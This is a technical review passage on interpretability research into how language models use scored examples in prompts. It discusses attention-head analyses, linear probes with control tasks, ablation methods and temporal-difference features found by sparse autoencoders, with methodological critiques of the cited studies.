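In some tasks, models seem to ignore the results of earlier attempts altogether. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, asked models to choose which genes to switch off to produce a particular effect in cells. The model chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and saw the measured results between rounds. In a second version, the researchers randomly shuffled the results among the genes. They counted how many of the chosen genes really had a strong effect, so a model that used the feedback should have done worse with the shuffled results.

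On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 such genes with true feedback and 57.6 with shuffled feedback. On another, the averages were 51.8 and 57.6. Two smaller open models showed no consistent benefit from true feedback either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models chose genes from prior knowledge.

The models contained some of the information needed to do better. When Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B's own representations of the genes to two standard statistical methods, at least one method beat the model on four of the five datasets. The largest difference was 147.8 genes to the model's 39.4.

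This is strong evidence that pretrained models do not always use the scores in a prompt. It is weaker evidence about prompts like Kaneko and Baldwin's, because choosing genes requires a model to generalise from the genes it has tested to thousands of others. A reward-weighted sum could help only if genes with similar effects had similar vectors. If they did not, a model might fail even with a working score-tracking head.

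*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the positive and negative results. Its experiments include numerical optimisation and speeding up code on particular hardware. It describes language models as "strong prior exploiters and weak open-ended searchers", and finds that feedback helps in domains their prior knowledge covers well but can make performance unstable elsewhere. On this view, a score helps a model choose among kinds of text it can already write. That would fit the return-conditioned explanation, in which most of the knowledge comes from training. Monea and colleagues' results with meaningless labels are harder to explain this way, since the models had to learn those labels from the prompt.

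Failures can also influence a model too much. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026) used a 20-billion-parameter language model to adjust simple controllers for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. In one version, the model saw the current controller's best, median and worst runs before revising it. It often concentrated on fixing the worst run even when most runs had succeeded, and this accounted for 76.6% of the revisions that made the pole-balancing controller worse. The model saw detailed records of the runs, not just texts with scores, so a vivid failure may have had more influence than its reward alone would give it. Wrong guesses also distracted Monea and colleagues' models. Together, these results suggest that a bad example's influence depends heavily on the task and on how the prompt presents it, whereas in a centred REINFORCE update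 it would depend only on the score.

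## Attention patterns and probes: where scores appear inside the model

Several explanations fit how models respond to scored examples, and looking inside the models could rule some out. In the construction, each key contains its example's score, so an attention head can give more weight to examples with higher scores. Kaneko and Baldwin looked for signs of both the stored scores and the weighting in five open-weight models. They measured where the models attend, searched for heads whose attention follows the scores, and trained probes to read the scores from hidden states. Song and colleagues searched for reward-sensitive heads in another model.

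### Attention to the text of each example

For each example in the prompt, Kaneko and Baldwin averaged the attention from newly generated tokens to that example's tokens over all layers and heads. The Spearman correlation between these averages and the scores ranged from 0.29 in Qwen3 4B to 0.43 in Llama 3 70B. In the layer of each model where the correlation was highest, it was between 0.46 and 0.71, and this layer was always between 69% and 85% of the way through the network.

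As with the probability changes, a general preference for recent text could produce this correlation. The control without scores on DROP is evidence against this, since the correlation was only 0.04, compared with 0.45 when the prompt gave the scores as decimals. But the control has the same weakness as before, because Kaneko and Baldwin don't say whether the texts stayed in ascending order.

Even if attention to the texts does depend on the scores, the constructed layer would not explain it. Each score comes after its text in the prompt, so the text's keys cannot contain the score. A model can still attend more to the best text if the position that generates the new output has already attended to the scores, because its query could then match the keys of the sixth text, for example. The query would then contain the information about which example is good, whereas in the theorem the query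 is constant and the keys contain the scores.

Averaging over tokens also makes the measure depend on length. A 10-token text that gets 20% of a head's attention averages 2% per token, while a 30-token text that gets 30% averages 1%, so the longer text ranks lower. If good outputs are shorter than bad ones, this alone could make the measure correlate with the scores.

### Heads whose keys follow the score

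To find individual score-tracking heads, Kaneko and Baldwin defined a Score Extraction Index (SEI), which uses the keys at the score tokens:

$$\mathrm{SEI} = \rho\big(\{q \cdot k_i\},\ \{r_i\}\big)$$

Here $q$ is a head's query at the position where generation starts, $k_i$ is its key at the token for example $i$'s score, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. The constructed head has an index of 1. In the trained models, the index averaged between 0.15 and 0.21 across all heads, but each model had some heads above 0.6, mostly in the middle to late layers. The fourth column of the table gives the number of heads that would exceed 0.6 by chance if the index came from one prompt with eight examples.

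| Model | Heads above 0.6 | Heads counted | Expected by luck on one prompt | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 256 | 15 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31 | 640 | 36 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 9 | 256 | 15 | 0.68 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 22 | 512 | 29 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7 | 144 | 8 | 0.65 |

A rank correlation over eight examples is very noisy. If a head's eight products were in random order, the index would exceed 0.6 about 5.7% of the time. Every model has slightly fewer high-index heads than random ordering would produce, so the counts from a single prompt would be no evidence.

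Kaneko and Baldwin don't report the number of prompts, but their highest values suggest that they averaged over many. On one prompt, about two of 256 random heads would reach an index of 0.83, but the highest in Llama 3 8B was 0.72. Averaging would remove such extremes. Over 100 prompts, a random head would almost never average 0.6, so the selected heads probably follow something consistent.

The index could reflect position, because a head that always prefers the most recent score token also has an index of 1 in an ascending list. To rule this out, Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores, and the selected heads' average index fell to 0.03. As with the shuffled control for probability changes, this drop supports their conclusion only if they compared the products with the original scores and left the texts in place.

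The head counts in the table are also hard to match with the models. The table has eight heads per layer for four models and four per layer for Qwen3 4B. Meta's published configuration for Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values, so there are 256 distinct key heads, which matches the table. But each query head has its own product with the key, and so its own index. Qwen3 4B has 32 query heads and eight key heads in each of its 36 layers, or 1,152 and 288 in total, and the table's count of 144 matches neither. Kaneko and Baldwin may have averaged some heads together or tested only a subset. Until this is clear, the share of heads that track scores is uncertain.

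A high index would also confirm only half of the mechanism, because the index uses only queries and keys. The mechanism also requires an earlier layer to copy the text's content to the score token, which the index doesn't measure. A probe trained to identify the text from the hidden state at its score token could test this.

### Separating score from position

Kaneko and Baldwin tried to separate the effects of score and position with a regression. For each head, they modelled the attention weight on example $i$ as

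$$\alpha_i = \beta_0 + \beta_r r_i + \beta_p p_i + \beta_s s_i + \epsilon$$

where $p_i$ is the example's position in the list and $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the query. They then computed a Score Dominance Ratio (SDR):

$$\mathrm{SDR} = \frac{|\beta_r|}{\max(|\beta_r|, |\beta_p|, |\beta_s|)}$$

The ratio averaged 0.79 to 0.89 in the heads with a high SEI and 0.27 to 0.35 over all heads. Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that scores are the main influence on attention in the selected heads.

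The ratio equals 1 when the score has the largest coefficient and is below 1 when position or similarity has a larger one. Llama 3 8B's ratio averages 0.84 over 12 heads, so position or similarity had a larger coefficient than the score in at least two of them. This could be true of all 12, since the average would be the same if each head had a ratio of 0.84.

The coefficients also depend on the units. Suppose the scores rise evenly from 0.1 to 0.8 over eight positions, and that score and position each add 0.07 to the attention weight between the first example and the last. The two influences are equally strong, but $\beta_r$ is 0.1 and $\beta_p$ is 0.01, so the ratio is 10. If the same scores are rescaled to run from 10 to 80, $\beta_r$ falls to 0.001 and the ratio to 0.1. Putting the variables on a common scale would avoid this problem, but Kaneko and Baldwin don't mention doing so.

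If the scores were evenly spaced, these coefficients could not be estimated, because score and position would be perfectly correlated and any division of the effect between them would fit equally well. Real scores have uneven gaps, so the coefficients can be estimated, but not precisely. If score and position have a correlation of 0.95, the standard errors of their coefficients are about three times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. The regression also assumes that position has a linear effect. If the effect of position on a head's attention rises steeply at the end of the list, the score coefficient may include part of that effect.

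Kaneko and Baldwin chose these heads because their key-query products rose with the scores, so the heads were likely to have a larger score coefficient than the average head. Putting the examples in random order would make score and position nearly independent, and choosing the heads on separate prompts would make the comparison with other heads fairer.

### Heads that attend to low rewards

For each of 100 creative writing questions, Song and colleagues put five of Qwen3-32B's earlier answers in a prompt and gave each answer a random reward of 1 or 10. A baseline prompt contained the same answers, all with a reward of 1. For every head in the last 32 layers, they measured how attention to each answer differed between the two prompts and correlated this difference with the answer's reward. Because the rewards were random, neither the quality of an answer nor its position could systematically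 create such a correlation.

Of the 2,048 heads, 597 had a correlation significant at $p < 0.05$, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 348 attended more to low-reward answers and 249 attended more to high-reward ones. Heads that favoured high-reward answers outnumbered those that favoured low-reward ones between 14 and 21 layers from the end. This range partly overlaps with the one where Kaneko and Baldwin found most of their high-index heads in Olmo 3 32B, 9 to 17 layers from the end. But the six layers nearest the output averaged only 12 significant heads each, compared with 30 in the six earliest layers tested.

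Many of these effects could be tiny. With 500 observations, a correlation of 0.09 is statistically significant, even though the reward then explains less than 1% of the variation in a head's attention.

The chance level also wrongly treats the five answers in a prompt as independent trials. They compete for the same attention, so each reward can change the attention to the other four answers. If each head's attention to an answer rose with the sum of the other four rewards and did not depend on the answer's own reward, about 17% of heads would pass the 5% threshold, still well below the 29% that Song and colleagues found. But all the heads shared the same random rewards, so one unusual draw could push many of them over the threshold. Repeating the experiment with newly drawn rewards would show whether the same heads pass again.

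Competition for attention could also explain some of the 348 heads. The researchers measured attention to the words of each answer, which apparently excluded the reward printed after it. Suppose a head attends to the number 10 wherever it appears, much as the constructed head attends to high scores. Attention weights sum to one, so each 10 takes attention away from all five answers. In prompts with many 10s, the answers receive less attention and more of them have high rewards, so attention and reward are negatively correlated. If nothing else affected the head's attention, the correlation would be about −0.45. For the head to be significant, the effect would need to explain only 4% of the variation in attention. A head that attends to high rewards could therefore be counted as one that attends to failures. Subtracting each prompt's average attention before calculating the correlations would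 largely remove this effect.

If many of the 348 heads do attend to bad answers, a purely positive weighting does not describe the model well. These heads might belong to the pairs of softmax heads, described earlier, that could centre the scores. Song and colleagues compare them to reinforcement learning, in which models learn from failures as well as successes. The heads could also help the model avoid repeating earlier answers, as some of the instructions in their main experiments required.

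Kaneko and Baldwin counted only heads with a strongly positive index, so they would have missed such heads in their own models.

### What a head writes

Attention weights alone are not enough to decide between these explanations. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the value and output matrices determine what a head writes. An example contributes $\alpha_i W_O v_i$ to the hidden state, and the size and direction of this vector both depend on more than $\alpha_i$.

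The three scored outputs from the earlier sections show how much the direction matters. At $\tau = 1$, a softmax head that favours high scores gives them weights of 0.472, 0.316 and 0.212, and a head that favours low scores gives them the same weights in reverse. If both heads copy the outputs, the combined weights are 0.684, 0.632 and 0.684, so the best and worst outputs have equal influence. If the second head instead writes the negative of what it reads, the attention patterns stay the same, but the combined weights become 0.260, 0 and −0.260, which are exactly proportional to the centred scores.

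An example's effect also depends on the length of the vector that the head's value and output matrices produce from it. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the best example and 30% to the worst, but their vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 1, the contributions have lengths of 0.07 and 0.3, and the worst example has over four times as much effect.

Measuring $\alpha_i W_O v_i$ for each example and comparing its direction with the text's representation would therefore be more informative than correlating scores with attention, because it would show whether a head that attends to bad examples moves the hidden state towards or away from them. Neither Kaneko and Baldwin nor Song and colleagues report this measurement.

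### Reading the scores with probes

A head can use the scores only if the hidden states contain them, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained a linear probe for each layer. The probe predicts an example's score from the hidden state at its score token:

$$\hat r_i = w^\top h_i + b$$

They trained the probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

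| Model | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The best layers were close to those with the most high-index heads. Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that the models explicitly represent the scores so that later layers can use them.

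A probe should be able to find the score here, because the token at that position is the score or part of it. The low values in the early layers are harder to explain. A score such as 0.82 may take up several tokens, which the model would have to combine before any one hidden state contains the whole number. The rise in later layers would then come from the model combining these tokens, and it might look the same for prices or page numbers. Training the same probe on other numbers in the prompt would test this.

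The probe might also be reading the example's position. If the eight scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted in ascending order, position alone predicts them with an $R^2$ of 7/9, or 0.78. The averages for the last third of the layers are between 0.74 and 0.84. Position would explain less if some questions have higher scores overall than others. Even with sorted random scores, position does not account for the best layers, which reach at least 0.85. But it could account for much of the rise across layers if later layers represent an example's place in the list more clearly.

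### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe reflects the representation or has learned the task itself. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

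| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear and neural network probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could also learn nearly any set of random tags. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Kaneko and Baldwin used a linear probe, which reduces this problem, but the linear probe in the ELMo test still memorised many of the random tags.

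Control tasks can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to recognise in the first layer. Similarly, the rise in $R^2$ through Kaneko and Baldwin's models might partly reflect how easily a probe can recognise and memorise score tokens in each layer.

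*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises these control tasks for being unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. This objection is weaker for scores, because the token 61 nearly always stands for the same number. A control task could assign each score token a random number and test whether the probe predicts it as well as the real score.

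*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control for position that could be adapted to scored examples. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which keeps the labels' relationship with position but removes everything else. All 50 main probes beat their controls. For scored examples, one could shuffle scores among examples at the same place in different lists. A probe that read only position would do equally well on the real and shuffled scores.

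### Readable but unused information

A probe that passes these controls still shows only that a hidden state contains the score, not that the model uses it. For example, one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) used only trials in which a model had chosen the wrong answer, and trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the right one. The probe succeeded on 74% of these trials, 37 times as often as chance, so the hidden state often contained the correct answer even though the model gave a different one.

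A layer can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the image that contain objects, but replacing those hidden states did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. A layer where the score is hard to read could therefore still be the one that determines the output.

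Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the information a probe detects with the information the model uses. They took a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, and used a sparse autoencoder to split those states into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

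They then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the difference between the features high on both lists and those high only for the probe was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. The probe's features therefore affected the answers more than random ones did, but alignment with the probe poorly predicted which features mattered most.

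A probe on scored examples can reach an $R^2$ of 0.9 even if the model barely uses the scores. The probe may be able to read a number from the score tokens because language models represent numbers in general.

### Random networks as a baseline

Some methods find apparent structure even in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that parts of the hidden states of a language model with random weights correlate with whether a film review is positive, and that a probe predicts this better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

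Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations in that example. Other findings are harder to dismiss because they are well above chance, even though a random network also produces them. The paper therefore recommends repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Twenty such networks are enough for a test at the 5% level. Deutch and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested untrained models.

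Trained models can pass the test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method for finding interpretable features in the individual dimensions of a model's hidden states. When applied to random versions of three models, the method found no features in two of them and a single incoherent feature in the third. Comparison with a random baseline can therefore distinguish real structure from an artefact.

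For Kaneko and Baldwin's probes, a random network would show how much of the $R^2$ comes from recognising the score tokens alone. It would be less useful for the Score Extraction Index, because a random network has not learned to attend more to recent text. The high-index heads could easily exceed that baseline even if they only track position. The better comparison for them is the same trained model with its examples in random order.

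## Ablation and other interventions: which components the behaviour depends on

A probe can show that a hidden state contains the scores. To find out whether the model uses them, experimenters change part of the network while it runs and measure how the output changes. An ablation removes a component's contribution, and ablation methods differ in what they replace it with.

### Ways to intervene on an attention head

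Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which leaves the selected heads' queries, keys and softmax unchanged. Deleting individual attention weights instead would make the softmax spread the lost attention over other tokens.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. The later layers have rarely or never received zeros from that head in training, so they may malfunction for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Mean ablation reduces this risk by replacing the output with its average over many prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with a vector the head produces on another, randomly chosen prompt.

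Output scaling multiplies the head's output by a constant $\gamma$, so $\gamma = 0$ is zero ablation. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a second prompt that differs from the original in one specific way, then copies an internal value from that run into the original run. The interchange interventions described earlier are patches whose effect the experimenter predicts in advance from an algorithm.

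The table applies these methods to the softmax version of the constructed head at $\tau = 1$, using the same three outputs as before.

| Intervention | What the head writes | Probability of best, middle, worst |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.260, 0.316) | 37.7%, 39.9%, 22.4% |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| Mean ablation, averaged over every assignment of the scores to the texts | (0, 0.333) | 29.4%, 41.1%, 29.4% |
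| Patch from a prompt with the best and worst scores exchanged | (−0.260, 0.316) | 22.4%, 39.9%, 37.7% |
| Scaling by 0.5 | (0.130, 0.158) | 35.7%, 36.7%, 27.5% |

Zero ablation removes both the plain average of the texts and the part that depends on the scores. Mean ablation removes only the score-dependent part if the average is taken over the same texts with the scores rearranged. An average over unrelated prompts would remove both. The size of an ablation effect therefore means little unless we know what replaced the head's output.

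### Halving and amplifying the score-tracking heads

Kaneko and Baldwin selected score-tracking heads, whose key-query products rose with the scores, and either halved their outputs or multiplied them by 1.5. They measured how this affected the correlation between scores and log-probability changes, and repeated the test on random heads from the same layers. They did not report removing the heads completely.

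If nothing else affected the output, halving or amplifying the constructed layer would not change this correlation, because the update would change in length but the examples would keep the same ranking. A drop in the correlation therefore shows how strong the heads' contribution is compared with everything else that changes the probabilities.

A simple model gives a standard for comparison. Suppose each log-probability change is the sum of a part proportional to the score, which comes entirely from the selected heads, and an unrelated part that scaling doesn't affect. If the correlation starts at $\rho$, scaling the heads by $\gamma$ changes it to

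$$\frac{\gamma k}{\sqrt{1 + \gamma^2 k^2}}, \qquad k = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

The "calculated" columns apply this formula to each model's correlation on DROP. They are only a rough guide, because Kaneko and Baldwin used rank correlations and don't state which tasks the scaling results cover.

| Model | Halved, reported | Halved, calculated | Times 1.5, reported | Times 1.5, calculated | Random heads, halved and times 1.5 |
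|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −35% | −42% | +18% | +26% | −3%, +2% |
| Llama 3 70B | −42% | −37% | +23% | +17% | −2%, +4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | −31% | −43% | +15% | +28% | −4%, +1% |
| Olmo 3 32B | −38% | −39% | +21% | +20% | −1%, +3% |
| Qwen3 4B | −33% | −45% | +16% | +32% | −3%, +2% |

The effects are large. In the three smaller models, the selected heads seem to supply much, but not all, of the score effect. In Olmo 3 32B they seem to supply nearly all of it, and in Llama 3 70B the changes are larger than the simple model allows. Other components in Llama 3 70B might push in the opposite direction, or later layers might respond more than proportionally. It is also surprising that 31 heads could have so much influence, since Song and colleagues found hundreds of heads in a smaller model whose attention changed with the reward.

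Removing these heads completely would help to settle how much the other heads contribute. The simple model, fitted to the 35% drop in Llama 3 8B, predicts that this would reduce a correlation of 0.58 to about 0.10. A much higher correlation would suggest that other components can compensate for the loss.

The random heads are a weak control because a random head may hardly attend to the examples, in which case scaling it would change little. Heads that attend to the score tokens just as much but don't favour high scores would be a better control.

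Because the examples are in ascending order, halving a head that attends mostly to recent examples, regardless of their scores, would also weaken the correlation. The intervention shows that the selected heads affect the behaviour, but not that they do so by reading scores.

### Zeroing the score tokens

In another experiment, Kaneko and Baldwin zeroed the "hidden representations at score token positions" one layer at a time. This barely changed the correlation in early layers. The correlation dropped most near the layer where attention followed the scores most closely (layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, for example), and slightly less in the final layers. They conclude that late layers causally process the score information.

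The result for early layers is strange if the ablation erased the whole hidden state. The hidden state is a running sum, so setting it to zero at the start erases the score before any head can copy it elsewhere. Later layers can't recover the score because it appears nowhere else in the prompt. Erasure should therefore do the most damage in early layers and less in later ones, where more heads have already read the scores. Zeroing the hidden state at the first layer should have much the same effect as leaving the scores out of the prompt, which almost eliminated the correlation on DROP.

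Kaneko and Baldwin may have zeroed something else. The table gives three possibilities.

| What the experiment zeroes at the score tokens | Expected effect in early layers | Expected effect in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | Almost complete loss | Smaller loss, because earlier heads have already read the scores |
| Only what the layer adds to the hidden state | Little loss if the number survives in the running sum | Loss where the layer adds something that later heads need |
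| Only what that layer's attention reads | Little loss if early heads don't use the scores | Loss where heads use the scores |

The reported curve fits either of the last two. If the ablation zeroed what the layer adds, late layers are still computing a usable form of the score. If it zeroed what attention reads, heads in late layers read information from the score tokens, which would support the construction more directly. A score may also cover several tokens, and the ablation may have zeroed only some of them, which would let the model recover the number from the rest.

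Even the most favourable version of the ablation would not isolate the effect of the scores, because the hidden state at the score token might also contain a copy of the text, and zeroing it would remove both. Replacing that hidden state with one from a prompt that has the same text but a different score would avoid this problem.

### Temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found evidence for a different algorithm. They describe Llama 3 70B as trained only to predict the next token, so their results bear more directly on pretraining than results from post-trained models do. They looked for the errors used in temporal-difference (TD) learning, the method behind some of the constructions described earlier, in a variant called Q-learning. Q-learning estimates a value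 $Q(s, a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and assumes that the agent will choose the best action next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is again the discount factor, not the scaling constant above.

To search for this quantity, they trained sparse autoencoders on the model's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors chosen from a large set. Its encoder produces a list of activations $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder uses them to produce a reconstruction $\tilde h$ of the original state $h$. Training minimises

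$$\|h - \tilde h\|_2^2 + \beta \|z\|_1^2$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps the activations few and small. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which researchers can compare with a variable from an algorithm. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each task and each of the model's 80 layers.

In the first task, the model chose Left or Right to enter one of two states, then chose again. Only the second choice earned points directly. The model played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random actions in the first seven episodes, and often learned the best policy. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

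Q-learning predicted the model's choices better than a version that valued only immediate rewards, with negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864 respectively (lower is better). A model based on repeating earlier actions did worse than chance. Even Q-learning fit the choices loosely, giving them an average probability of about 55% if its negative log-likelihood covers only the 4,600 choices the model made itself, or about 63% if it also covers the random episodes, compared with 50% for guessing.

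The feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Setting it to zero made the model earn fewer points and behave less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make the model behave less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 weakened the match between features in later layers and both the values and the TD errors.

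In the second task, the model was given the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid and predicted their next actions. Randomising the rewards made its predictions worse, so they depended on the rewards as well as the sequence of moves. The team zeroed four features, each from a different layer and each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. This made the predictions significantly worse, while zeroing control features had little effect.

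The third task had no rewards. The model read a random walk through 15 connected words and predicted the next word. TD learning can still estimate which words are likely to come up later in the walk. The resulting errors correlated at 0.60 with the best features, compared with 0.18 for a measure of surprise based on counting transitions. Zeroing the best-matching feature reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The maximum was 25%, because each word had four equally likely successors. Most of the learned ability remained, since guessing among all 15 words would give 6.7%.

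Demircan and colleagues report that nearly all the analyses they repeated on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave qualitatively similar results. They acknowledge that their autoencoders are task-specific and that they don't know which circuits compute the features.

### Whether this is a different algorithm

The experiments are good evidence that the model tracks something like reward surprise and uses it, but weaker evidence that it runs Q-learning.

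One simple alternative is that Llama repeats the actions from the best episode so far, much like copying the top-scoring example. Demircan and colleagues tested this look-up model. It fitted the first task worse than Q-learning, but its predictions on the original grid were very similar to Llama's. On a seven-by-seven grid with random starting points, the look-up model stayed near chance while Llama still learned to predict the moves, which is good evidence against pure copying.

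They did not compare Llama with a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE, which weights each action by the total reward of its episode. Such a method would also learn to make a first choice that earns nothing immediately, but it can disagree with Q-learning. Suppose Left leads to 9 points or 1 point depending on the second choice, while Right leads to 6 points either way, and the agent has tried each combination once. Q-learning eventually prefers Left, which it values at about 9 because it assumes that the best second choice will follow. REINFORCE would push towards Right, because after subtracting the average total of 5.5, the totals add up to −1 for Left and +1 for Right. Testing the model on cases like this would compare the two algorithms directly.

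TD learning and REINFORCE are also closer in prompts of scored outputs, because each attempt receives its score immediately and no later state follows. The TD error is then $r - v$, the score minus the value the model expected, and REINFORCE subtracts a baseline in the same way. A TD feature could therefore help provide the centred scores that the REINFORCE match requires, although nobody has looked for one in such prompts.

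The control features are also a weak comparison. The feature least related to TD errors may have little to do with the task, in which case zeroing it would barely affect behaviour. A stricter control would zero an equally active feature that tracks something simpler, such as the latest reward. For the first task, the team also averaged the TD error over the last four transitions because this fitted the model's behaviour and features well, so some of the match may come from that choice.

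These results weaken any argument that sensitivity to rewards must come from a policy gradient. They do not rule out reward-weighted aggregation in other prompts, since one model can use different methods for different tasks.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Research on other kinds of attention head shows how much an ablation result depends on the task and the controls. The induction heads discussed earlier continue repeated patterns by attending to the tokens that came right after previous occurrences of the current token.

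Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested induction heads in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their prompts repeated several sequences made of the same random tokens in different orders. The token after "c" might be "a" in one sequence and "b" in another, so predicting it required identifying the current sequence. When they zeroed all the induction heads, the two smaller models performed at chance, and the largest performed much worse than before but still above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

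They also zeroed a single earlier head through which each token attended to the one before it. If that head only passed on the previous token's identity, zeroing it should have stopped the next layer's induction head from finding successor tokens. The induction head still found successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right sequence. This result is more informative than a drop in accuracy because it shows which intermediate step failed. For score-tracking heads, one could zero a head that seems to copy texts to their score tokens, then check whether later heads still favour high scores but write the wrong content.

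Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion about ordinary few-shot tasks. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, such as translating into French. To find the function-vector heads, they gave a model ten examples with shuffled answers, which hides the task. They then used activation patching to restore the model's ability to do the task, rather than remove it, by replacing one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers. They measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

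Yin and Steinhardt found that, across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, mean-ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than mean-ablating induction heads. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, but some heads score highly on both the induction and function-vector measures. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while preserving the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

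The two sets of results are compatible, since continuing a repeated pattern of random tokens is a different task from answering a new case. Which heads matter more also depends on the measure. Earlier work on induction heads measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy.

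Kaneko and Baldwin's score-tracking heads might overlap with function-vector heads in the same way. If some of them carry the instruction to write a better output, halving them would weaken the model's response to scores even if their attention to scores had no effect. Repeating the scaling test without the top function-vector heads would check this. Yin and Steinhardt also identified heads on one set of tasks and measured ablation effects on others, which would help here too.

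### How other components compensate

An ablation can have a small effect even if the component matters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that the effect on in-context learning depends on which heads are removed together, and isn't the sum of each head's separate contribution. For example, a feed-forward layer might use information from two heads but work reasonably well with either one alone. Removing one head at a time would then make both seem unimportant, even though removing them together would destroy the ability.

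Normalisation also partly compensates for an ablation. Modern transformers rescale the hidden state before each layer, so removing one contribution makes the others larger. Suppose two contributions at right angles have lengths 3 and 4, so their sum has length 5. After the sum is rescaled to length 1, the second contribution has length 0.8. Without the first, it has length 1, an increase of 25%, although no component has changed its behaviour.

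The word-sequence experiment by Demircan and colleagues may be an example of compensation. After they zeroed the TD feature in layer 64, features in later layers soon matched the TD error again, although the model's representation of the sequence remained damaged. Later layers may have recomputed the error from the prompt, or other features in layer 64 may have carried the same information.

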